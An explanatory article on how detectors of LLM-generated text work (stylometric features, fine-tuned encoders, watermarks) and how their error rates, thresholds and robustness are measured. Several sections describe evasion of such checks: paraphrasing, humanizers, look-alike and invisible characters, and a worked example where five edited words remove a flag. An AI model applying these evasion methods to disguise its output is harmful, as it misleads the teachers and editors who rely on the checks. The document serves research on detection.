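# Detectors of LLM-generated text: how they work and how well they withstand paraphrasing, editing and deliberate evasion

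## What a text detector does and how its mistakes are counted

A detector of LLM-generated text estimates whether a large language model (LLM) produced a passage. An LLM is a program that predicts the next piece of a text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Teachers run detectors on essays and editors run them on submissions, and the detectors sometimes flag writing that a person produced. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who learned from a prospective client that several detectors had flagged a sample McGraw had written unaided. Detectors in such cases usually have only the words on the page to analyze, so detection depends on whether a model's words differ statistically from a person's, and on whether that difference survives changes to the text.

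### How a model writes, and what it leaves behind

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a whole word or part of one, and the model can use only the tokens on a set list, called its vocabulary. Before adding a token, the model uses the text so far to work out how likely each token on the list is to come next (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 40%, "floor" 15%, and "parliament" almost zero.

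Developers usually skew sampling towards the most likely tokens, because text with many unlikely tokens soon stops making sense. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the common settings. A lower "temperature" makes the choices less random. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and "top-p" sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability.

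People don't filter their words this way when they write. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) compared machine-written articles, most of them by OpenAI's early model GPT-2, with children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's 100 most likely predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine-written ones.

Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI tested how restricting a model to its most likely tokens affects detection. They trained a simple classifier, which looks only at single words and word pairs, to tell the output of the largest GPT-2 from ordinary web text. The classifier was right 74% of the time when the model sampled from its whole distribution and 93% when it sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens. Guessing would give 50%. The model and the type of classifier were the same in both cases, so the restriction made the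 text much easier to detect.

A single word carries very little of this evidence, so detectors need longer passages. The best detector that Solaiman and colleagues built passed 90% accuracy at roughly 70 English words. Text carries no evidence at all when the writer has no choice about what to write. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

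Some detectors measure features of style, others use a fine-tuned encoder (a neural network that turns a text into numbers), and "zero-shot" detectors need no labelled examples because they use word probabilities from an existing language model. Errors are counted the same way for all of them.

### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

A detector gives each text a score, and by convention a higher score means more machine-like. The score alone accuses nobody. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. If s is the score and t the threshold, two numbers describe what happens:

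- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts with s > t, which the detector flags wrongly.
- The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts with s > t, which it flags rightly. Papers call this the true-positive rate, or TPR.

Raising a detector's threshold makes it wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores of human and AI texts do not overlap. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) therefore treats the threshold as a policy choice. An institution sets the highest false positive rate (FPR) it will tolerate, say 0.5%, then finds which detector catches the most AI text within that limit. Researchers often use the "detection rate at 1% FPR", which is the share of AI texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

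The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Many papers lead with AUROC, and it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales, but it can badly mislead anyone who means to act on a flag.

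For example, suppose that two of 100 human texts score above every AI text and the other 98 score below every AI text. A random AI text then outscores a random human text 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent. But a threshold that flags only one of the human texts must lie between the two highest human scores. That puts it above every AI text's score, so the detection rate is zero.

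AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible FPR from 0 to 100% with equal weight, so the range below 1%, where a careful school would want to operate, counts for only a hundredth of the average. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) criticizes this equal weighting and proposes a version of the measure in which the weight has halved by an FPR of 5%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) found that AUROC most closely tracked the detection rate at FPRs between 40% and 60%, which are too high for practical use because the detector would wrongly accuse about half of all honest writers.

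Real detectors show the gap too. The table compares results from Tufts and colleagues with those from Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*. Tufts and colleagues pooled seven writing tasks and several languages, while Perrone and Romano tested English news, stories and web text.

| Detector | What it had to tell from human text | Source | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Text straight from a model | Perrone and Romano | 0.990 | 91% |
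| Fast-DetectGPT | Human text that a model had rewritten | Perrone and Romano | 0.874 | 31% |
| Binoculars | Model output, all tasks pooled | Tufts and colleagues | 0.849 | 58% |
| LogRank | Model output, all tasks pooled | Tufts and colleagues | 0.776 | 9% |
| Wild | Model output, all tasks pooled | Tufts and colleagues | 0.684 | 11% |

An AUROC in the high 0.80s does not by itself show whether a detector is useful. LogRank has a clearly higher AUROC than Wild but catches slightly fewer AI texts at the strict threshold. In one study, a detector with an AUROC of 0.874 had a detection rate of 31%, while in the other, one with a lower AUROC reached 58%. On one task, Tufts and colleagues found a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught under 20% of AI texts at 1% FPR.

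When researchers report a detection rate at 1% FPR, the 1% is guaranteed only for the human texts on which they set the threshold. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), thresholds for nine detectors carried over well to new human texts from the same two collections, flagging 1.1% of them in one and 0.9% in the other. Thresholds can carry over less well to texts from another source. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) set thresholds for a 1% FPR on peer reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and applied them to reviews from another, NeurIPS. The FPR was 0.9% for Binoculars but as high as 10.6% for a detector based on GLTR's word ranks. Both sets of reviews come from the same academic field, whereas student essays differ more from the news articles and web pages on which a school's detector may have been tuned.

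### Why the share of AI texts matters

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how many of the texts came from a model, which the person reading the flag seldom knows. Even if a detector's false positive rate really is 1%, the share of its accusations that are wrong may not be 1%.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has an 80% detection rate and a 1% FPR. If 100 of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so about one flag in ten is false. If only 20 are AI-written, the same detector at the same threshold flags 16 of them and about 10 of the 980 human essays, so nearly two flags in five are false. If none are AI-written, it still flags about 10 essays, all of them wrongly.

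If p is the share of AI texts, D the detection rate and F the FPR, the share of flags that are correct is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). When p is small, wrong flags far outnumber correct ones unless F is even smaller. This is why the debate over detectors focuses so much on whether the FPR is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, differences that barely affect the AUROC.

Even a low FPR can produce many false positives when a detector checks many papers. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin in August 2023. It pointed out that it had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% FPR could have meant about 750 were wrongly flagged.

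### Ways a text may change before a detector sees it

AI text is often changed before it reaches a detector. Light editing means limited changes, such as a person tidying some sentences or a model polishing them. Paraphrasing, usually done with software, rewords a whole passage while keeping its meaning. Word substitution replaces single words and leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged. Other changes affect individual characters. Tufts and colleagues list typing errors, invisible formatting characters, and look-alike characters. A reader may not notice the invisible or look-alike characters, but they change the character codes the computer receives, so it may split the text into different tokens. Humanizers are products sold to rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing, and they may combine several of these changes.

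Not all of this is evasion, since many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve the English. Perrone and Romano therefore separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording, because in these texts a person supplied the content but a model supplied most of the wording. Whether a detector should flag such a text depends on the rules of the school or journal, not on any error rate. Studies that count these texts as AI-written will report different error rates for the same detector than studies that count them as human.

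### From GLTR to the commercial products

The modern tools date from 2019, the year of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February but held back the largest version for nine months, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In June, Gehrmann and colleagues published GLTR, a visual aid that helped readers judge a text but gave no verdict itself. It coloured each word by its rank among a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Nearly unbroken green and yellow suggested that a machine had written the text. In a test, 35 students told real from generated texts with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

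OpenAI released a detector with the largest GPT-2 model. The detector was a fine-tuned version of the encoder RoBERTa, and Solaiman and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy on a test set that was half GPT-2 output and half web text. They expected a "cat and mouse game" between better detection and better generation, and did not think the text alone would be enough to detect generated writing in the long run.

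Detection became a consumer business after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Edward Tian, a Princeton undergraduate, released GPTZero online in January 2023. It first relied on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and on how much the sentences varied. In autumn 2023 the company replaced both with a trained classifier. Turnitin offered a detector to universities within months of ChatGPT's launch.

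OpenAI released a new classifier on 31 January 2023. It reported that, on a deliberately hard set of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, the example above, with 100 AI essays in 1,000, would produce 26 correct accusations and 81 wrong ones. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing "its low rate of accuracy".

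That episode is a poor guide to today's products. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and found that most did very well on their texts. Pangram's rates for both kinds of error were close to zero. The old RoBERTa approach did worse.

### Watermarks and provider logs

Two other methods, watermarking and logging, need the model provider's cooperation. To watermark a text, the provider uses a secret key to favour some acceptable tokens over others as the model writes, and a checker with the same key counts how often the favoured tokens appear. With logging, the provider stores its model's output, and a checker searches it for a close match to the suspect passage. *Beyond Detection* (2026) lists this approach under information retrieval. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (2025) notes that access to the generation process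 is unavailable in many situations.

Watermarks have nonetheless become common. Nemecek and colleagues report that Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024. Anthropic marks the output of every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, the day the marking duties in the EU's AI Act took effect. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only some business customers and eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and educational institutions, can check for the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that human writing may carry the mark even if Claude only proofread it, and that heavy rewriting can make the mark undetectable.

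## Detectors built on measured features of style

Even without a watermark or a provider's logs, a checker can measure features of a text, such as the length of its sentences or the number of different words in it. Scholars call this stylometry, and they used it long before language models existed, usually to work out who wrote a disputed text. AI-text detectors of this kind use the same method to judge whether a person or a model wrote a text.

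### From counts to a verdict

The builder of a detector first picks the features to count. Common ones are:

- the average length of the sentences and how much it varies;
- the frequency of punctuation marks and of function words such as "the", "of" and "but";
- lexical diversity, most simply the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words ("the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5);
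- lexical density, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs;
- grammatical constructions such as nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness").

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so comparing the ratios of a 200-word answer and a 2,000-word essay would mostly measure their difference in length. One remedy, mentioned in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), is to calculate the ratio within a fixed-size window that moves through the text and average the results.

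"Burstiness" has two meanings. It often means variation in sentence length, which can be measured by counting words. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, GPTZero used it in 2023 to mean variation in perplexity, which takes a language model to measure. A text can have one kind of variation without the other. For example, its long and short sentences may be equally predictable.

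Even sentence length is of limited use for detection. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, compared the openings of Wikipedia articles with model-written entries on the same subjects. The average sentence had 24.0 tokens in Wikipedia and 22.3 in GPT-4's entries. Average sentence length varied about twice as much among Wikipedia articles as among GPT-4's entries. This difference in variation appears only across many texts, so it is little help with a single essay, and some of it probably arises because many different people wrote the Wikipedia articles.

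Once the builder has chosen the features, software counts them in texts of known origin. For grammatical features, it first has to label each word's part of speech. The builder then trains a simple classifier on the counts. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A tree ensemble combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features.

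The last step is to identify which features drove the verdict. In logistic regression, each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its value. Tree ensembles have no single weight per feature, so researchers often compute Shapley values instead. These divide the score among the features by averaging how much each one changes the score when added to different combinations of the others.

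### An example with three features

Suppose a logistic regression uses three features, with weights invented for this example. A 200-word passage contains ten nominalizations and one "but", and its sentence lengths have a standard deviation of six words. An editor then replaces three of the nominalizations with plainer words and changes two "ands" to "buts".

| Feature | Weight | Value before | Contribution before | Value after | Contribution after |
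|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations per 100 words | +0.5 | 5 | +2.5 | 3.5 | +1.75 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | −0.25 | 6 | −1.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| "But", "however" and "although" per 100 words | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Constant | | | +1 | | +1 |
| Sum, z | | | 1.5 | | −0.25 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^−z), which is 0.82 before the edit and 0.44 after it. With a threshold of 0.5, changing five of the 200 words is enough to remove the flag. The table also shows that nominalizations contributed most to the original flag.

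The same five changes would have less effect on a longer text. In a 1,000-word text with the same starting rates, they would lower z by only 0.35 instead of 1.75, and the text would still be flagged.

### Results on familiar kinds of text

Heather Desaire, a chemist at the University of Kansas, built an early detector of this type. In June 2023 she, Chua and Isom reported that it could tell scientists' writing from ChatGPT's with over 99% accuracy, using only 20 features. Some were habits that any reader could notice, such as the scientists' long paragraphs and frequent use of "but", "however" and "although".

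That November, the group turned to chemistry papers in Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023), *Accurately detecting AI text when ChatGPT is told to write like a chemist*. According to Scientific American's *‘ChatGPT Detector’ Catches AI-Generated Papers with Unprecedented Accuracy*, the group trained the detector on 100 published introductions and 200 that GPT-3.5 had written from the papers' titles or abstracts. On new texts, the detector caught 100% of the introductions written from titles and 98% of those written from abstracts. ZeroGPT, a general-purpose detector, caught roughly 35–65%. ChemistryViews reports that accuracy stayed between 92% and 98% with new prompts, including some meant to hide the use of AI.

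When the group then tried the detector on university newspaper articles written by people, it got most of them wrong. Desaire acknowledged the trade-off, saying the group was "really going after accuracy" on one type of paper. The newspaper result is a warning about the method regardless of the model, even though the models in that test are now old.

Przystalski and colleagues also kept to one kind of text. They used about 2,400 Wikipedia openings and entries written by six models, most around ten sentences long. A tree ensemble distinguished Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 94% accuracy using a ready-made set of 196 style features, and 98% using the frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite", while Wikipedia had more dates and proper names. Dates and names are as typical of encyclopedias as of human writing, and a student's reflective essay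 might contain neither.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, covered more kinds of text, from academic papers and news to fiction and television scripts. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each human text, gave a model the first chunk and asked it to write the next 500 words in the same style. They then compared its continuation with the real second chunk on 66 features, mostly grammatical. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalizations 2.1 times as often.

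The team could also examine where this style comes from, because Meta publishes its Llama 3 models in two versions: a base version that only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Only the base models used most features at nearly human rates. A classifier similar to logistic regression could tell their text from human text with about 75% accuracy, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make a model's prose easier to recognize, and there is little reason to expect size alone to remove the difference.

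These differences are large on average, but they are not safe grounds for accusing an individual. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to identify whether a person or one of the six models wrote each text, it attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model. They were studying style and said they did not intend to build a detector, but a school that used these differences to detect generated text would face the same overlap between human and model writing.

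### Whether the features transfer

Detectors in use will encounter models and kinds of writing that were not in their training data. When Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on abstracts of scientific papers, some of them written by GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifiers trained on Llama's base models did no better than chance. This is partly because models differ from each other as well as from people. For example, the GPT-4o models joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people did, while the Llama 3 models did so more often, so a weight on this feature that helps detect one family makes it harder to detect the other.

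Przystalski and colleagues found that their detector did moderately worse on a model missing from its training data. It caught 88% of GPT-4's entries, down from over 99% when GPT-4 was included. Performance fell much more on new kinds of text. When they trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents from a public benchmark and tested on reviews and news, their two feature sets had macro-F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.54, compared with 0.66 for a simple baseline. Macro-F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing when the two classes are equally common.

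The broadest test is by El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They computed 284 features on texts from 30 models in seven families. The texts covered ten kinds of source, including restaurant reviews, news summaries and stories. Their classifier, like logistic regression, gives each feature one weight.

| What the training data left out | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
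|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| The kind of text | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| The model family | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The AUROC barely changed while the macro-F1 fell sharply, because the threshold set in training was wrong for the new texts. When training included neither the model family nor the kind of text being tested, accuracy was only 69%. A school could reset the threshold using essays written before ChatGPT, but without such essays it would not know that the threshold was wrong.

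El Attar and colleagues then removed the features one group at a time. Most groups hardly mattered, or helped in one setting and hurt in another. The exception was "lexical richness", a group of three features: the type-token ratio, lexical density and a count of rare words. In a test on four kinds of text and two models that were not in the training data, GPT-4 and the much more recent GPT-5.6-sol, removing those three features cut the macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.58. Using only those three raised it to 0.89. From the other 281 features, the classifier had apparently learned patterns in the training texts that did not hold elsewhere.

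This is the best evidence that some stylistic differences persist across models, but the rare-word count depends on the other texts in the test collection, because it counts the words in a text that occur in none of them. A teacher with one essay has no such collection, and the count would change with the other essays used for comparison. The experiment removed the three features together, so it doesn't show how well the other two would work without the rare-word count.

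Measured differences between human and AI text also depend on which human writers are compared. Fredrick and Craven, in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (2025), compared 50 student essays in English as a second language with 50 texts by ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT's vocabulary was more diverse. Massaro, in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), finds the opposite for literary style, with people using a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases. Both findings can be right, but a detector that treats low diversity as a sign of AI would tend to flag the language learners, and one that treats high diversity as a sign of AI would tend to flag the novelists. Kirichenko argues, correctly it seems, that a feature cannot provide a universal threshold if it is higher in AI text for some comparison groups and lower for others.

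Kirichenko's own experiments, on 1,882 Russian documents, show how easily a classifier can pick up something other than style. In the typical test, a document's source alone was enough to separate human from machine texts perfectly, so any feature that revealed the source would have looked like an excellent sign of AI. In another test, removing emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but altered what the software counted as a heading, which flipped a confident "machine" verdict to "human".

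### What editing does to the counts

A model can leave its style on a text just by editing it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when models made only minimal edits to people's essays, the use of adjectives rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. If people revise a model's draft this lightly, most of the draft's grammatical patterns will remain.

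Light edits by a model are less likely to trigger a flag than extensive ones. Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024), in *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, trained a detector on 1,000 human introductions and ChatGPT's rewrites of the same 1,000, so that it could not rely on differences in subject matter. The detector computed 23 features for each paragraph and averaged the paragraphs' scores. It wrongly flagged about 1% of new human introductions. It caught more than 85% of those that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, but only about 30% of those that ChatGPT was told to edit for grammar.

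In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on linguistic features achieved an AUROC of only 0.65 in separating original scientific texts from versions modified by a model. With so much overlap, a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging unaided writers will miss most of the edited texts. A model's effect on style also depends on the writer. In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), more advanced models raised the lexical diversity of English learners' writing, but mainly for the stronger students. Two students who used the same tool in the same way could therefore get different detector scores.

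### Low cost and readable reasons

One advantage of this method is that building a detector takes little data or computation. Desaire's chemistry detector needed only 300 training texts, and Przystalski and colleagues used about a million words of Wikipedia. Neither group had to train a neural network. A journal could therefore build a detector for its own papers and rebuild it when language models change. This is useful because the method works best on one kind of text.

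The other advantage is that people can dispute the reasons for a score. A student who learns that an essay scored high because it had few dates and names can reply that the assignment called for none. Readable reasons also help builders catch their own mistakes. Przystalski and colleagues found that stray double spaces were part of what identified Llama 2, one of their models, so they removed every feature involving spaces from their tests of human against machine text. A detector without readable reasons might have relied on the same spaces without anyone noticing.

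## Detectors built by fine-tuning a language encoder

To build a detector on a language encoder, the builder collects human and AI texts, labels them, and trains the network to tell the two groups apart. The network learns whatever features separate them, without anyone choosing those features, so it can use patterns that nobody has a name for.

### From tokens to a probability

An encoder turns a text's tokens into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole text. Its developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled writing. RoBERTa, for example, learned to fill in hidden tokens. Pretraining teaches the encoder a good deal about grammar and meaning, so the builder of a detector doesn't have to train a model from scratch.

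To make the detector, the builder adds one small layer on top. Mady and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, give its usual form:

p = σ(W·h + b)

Here h is the text's vector, W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the sum into p, the estimated probability that a model wrote the text. This last step is a logistic regression on the encoder's numbers instead of on counted features. Training usually adjusts the encoder as well as the last layer.

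Training needs a measure of how wrong p is. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human text. Suppose the network gives a text p = 0.8. If a model wrote the text, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If a person wrote it, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The software works out how each weight in the network affects the loss and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The correction grows with the gap between p and y, which is 0.2 for the AI text and 0.8 for the human one. A text that the network already classifies correctly with 99% confidence changes almost nothing.

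### What else the network can learn

During training, the network can lower its loss by using any difference between the human and AI texts, even one unrelated to authorship, such as length or topic. Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generated Text Detection*, therefore split their data by topic, so that a detector could not do well on the test by memorizing the topics it had trained on.

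Formatting is another shortcut. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a simple classifier that counted only surface marks and stock phrases, such as em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type and "Moreover". It reached an AUROC of 0.76–0.82 on one public benchmark and 0.88–0.91 on another. A network could get much of its accuracy from the same clues, and pasting the text into a plain-text box removes many of them.

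The network can also learn patterns specific to one generator. Mady and colleagues trained several detectors on texts by people and by GPT-3.5, then tested them on other collections without changing the threshold. One detector, which combined the encoder BERT with 30 style features, detected 98% of ChatGPT's texts but only 13% of the peer reviews written by Meta's LLaMA.

The two plain encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, learned different things from the same training texts. Both were over 98% accurate on new answers of the kind they were trained on, but that accuracy didn't predict their errors on other kinds of human writing. BERT wrongly flagged 10% of human-written Wikipedia articles and about 42% of human-written scientific abstracts, while RoBERTa wrongly flagged 52% of the articles and none of the abstracts.

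### The first RoBERTa detectors

OpenAI built its 2019 detector for GPT-2 by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language encoder. Solaiman and colleagues found that this worked consistently better than fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. A detector trained on the output of large GPT-2 models also worked well on the output of smaller ones, but one trained on small models' output was worse at detecting text from the large ones. This was an early sign that a detector could become less accurate as generators improved.

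In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the HC3 dataset by collecting answers from people and from ChatGPT to the same questions. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 0.998 on whole English answers. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They suspected that giveaway phrases, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers and "Hmm" in people's, might explain this score, but removing every sentence that contained one lowered it by only 0.001.

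Short texts were a bigger problem. The detector trained on whole answers fell to an F1 of 0.82 on single sentences. Training on single sentences brought the F1 back to 0.98, so some of the drop came from the mismatch in length rather than a lack of evidence in the sentences.

### Training against altered text

A detector that has seen only untouched AI text may fail on reworded text. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, addressed this by training a detector and a paraphraser against each other. They took 160,000 human-written web texts and had a language model continue each one from its first 30 tokens. Training then repeated a cycle:

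1. The paraphraser, a smaller language model, rewords the AI texts.
2. The detector, a RoBERTa model, estimates how likely each reworded text is to be human. The paraphraser's weights shift towards wordings that raise this estimate.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original AI texts and the reworded ones.

With p as the probability of AI authorship, the detector's loss for one set of matching texts is:

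L = −log(1 − p(human)) − λ log p(original AI) − λ log p(reworded AI)

Each human text comes with two AI texts, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to give human and AI text equal weight. The cycle ends when the detector's AUROC on separate validation texts stops improving. The extra training made RADAR worse at detecting unaltered AI text, with an average AUROC of about 0.86 compared with 0.90 for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. RADAR's average was also about 0.86 when GPT-3.5 had reworded the text.

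Training a detector on one kind of alteration may not protect it against another. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences by their "attack success rate", the share of altered AI texts that get past the detector. Against a detector trained on texts with small edits, mixed edits succeeded 5% of the time, but paraphrasing succeeded 55% of the time. Against one trained on paraphrases, paraphrasing succeeded 6% of the time and mixed edits 32%.

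GREATER trains the detector alongside an adversary that alters the words most important to the verdict. Both are updated in the same training step, so the altered texts become harder to detect as the detector improves. For each AI text, the detector's loss adds the cross-entropy for the original to that for the altered version, so the detector is penalized when an alteration flips its verdict. Across all the alterations tested, altered texts evaded an ordinary fine-tuned encoder 45% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% for GREATER. GREATER's own adversary still succeeded 46% of the time.

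The attack success rate does not measure false positives, so a detector that flagged every text would have a perfect rate of 0%. False positives are a particular risk here because the adversary alters only AI texts. The detector could learn to treat odd word choices as a sign of AI and wrongly flag text by people who write unusual English.

### Matched pairs and retraining on errors

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company Pangram trained its detector. Pangram started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. For each human document used in training, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a restaurant review, for instance, would be a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating. Pangram also removed giveaways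 from the mirrors, such as an opening line that announces the essay. Because the human and generated texts are roughly matched in topic, length and format, the network is less able to use those features to tell them apart.

Pairing isn't enough by itself. OpenAI had already paired human articles with model-written continuations for the classifier it withdrew in 2023, according to Hu and colleagues. Pangram's more distinctive step was to retrain on the detector's errors. Emi and Spero found that adding more randomly chosen texts stopped improving accuracy at about 98%, because most texts were so easy that their loss was close to zero and they barely changed the model's weights.

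They therefore ran the partly trained detector over the pool of human documents and added the ones it wrongly flagged to the training set, each with a new mirror. They then trained the detector again and repeated the process for as long as it improved. The mirrors matter here too, because without them the network could learn that a certain kind of writing is always human and miss AI texts of that kind.

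The FPR fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on about four million human documents kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These are the company's own figures for a 2024 version. The held-out documents came from the same sources as the training pool, so the figures mainly show how well the method works on familiar kinds of writing. Only 23,000 of the 28 million documents were student writing, too few for the rounds of error collection. Later detectors, including the one in *DAMAGE* (2025), have used the same pairing.

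### Human text as the outlier

Even 28 million documents cannot cover every way people write. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes ordinary two-class training poorly suited to the task. Such training draws a boundary between the AI texts and whichever human texts the builder collected, so a new kind of human writing may be misclassified as AI. They propose modelling only the AI texts and treating everything else as human.

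One version of their method computes a centre, c, from the vectors of the AI training texts. It then trains the encoder to pull those vectors towards the centre by minimizing their average squared distance from it:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − c‖²

At test time, the detector classifies a text as AI-written if its vector lies close enough to c, and as human-written otherwise. A second term in the training loss uses labelled human-written and AI-written texts to push the two groups apart.

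On a collection covering 27 generators and ten kinds of text, this approach reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary classification layer. At a 95% detection rate, it cut the FPR from 76% to 9%, which is still too high for accusing anyone.

AI text varies too. If a new model writes differently, its vectors may fall outside the region the detector has learned, and the detector will take its texts for human. The results give this concern some support, since the detector did worse on models missing from the training data (AUROC 0.934) than on missing kinds of text (0.979).

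### Long documents

Encoders accept only a limited amount of text at once. For RoBERTa the limit is 512 tokens, or roughly 360 English words. A detector usually handles a longer document by cutting it into segments, scoring each one and combining the results.

The rule for combining segment scores affects the error rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written segments. If its errors were independent, a human-written report of 20 segments would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one false flag. Errors within one person's writing probably cluster, so the actual chance would be lower. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of a single wrongly scored segment, but it can also hide one AI-written paragraph in a long human document.

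Some products can label a text as a mixture of AI and human writing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, explain that Pangram labels an article "mixed" when it confidently classifies some segments as AI and others as human. The label does not distinguish between a journalist who asked a language model to write a few paragraphs and one who asked it to polish existing ones.

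### Translations, summaries and paraphrases

HC3's questions left people and ChatGPT free to answer as they liked. *HC3 Plus* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers tasks in which a source text fixes most of the content. ChatGPT translated, summarized or paraphrased human-written texts. The detector had to distinguish ChatGPT's translations and summaries from human ones, and its paraphrases from the original human questions. The table gives the accuracy of two RoBERTa detectors on the English texts.

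| Training texts | Answers | Translations | Summaries | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.4% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 83.0% |
| All four tasks | 98.8% | 71.4% | 99.2% | 96.5% |

Training on the new tasks solved most of the problem for summaries and paraphrases, but not for translations, where human and ChatGPT versions can be almost identical. In one French example, the human translator wrote that the Philippines "are not taking part in the end of the world", and ChatGPT wrote that they "are not participating" in it.

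Mady and colleagues tested their encoders on the same material and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts correctly classified as human. BERT's score fell from 98.3% on answers to 86.0% on the other three tasks, and RoBERTa's fell from 99.5% to 86.6%. Translations probably account for most of the drop, because they make up just over half of the test texts and Su and colleagues' retrained detector made nearly all its errors on these tasks when classifying translations.

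ChatGPT produced these test texts by translating, summarizing or paraphrasing human text, although Perrone and Romano describe them as ChatGPT answers that were later translated, summarized or paraphrased. The drop therefore shows how detectors perform when the source text leaves a model little freedom, not how well paraphrasing disguises AI writing.

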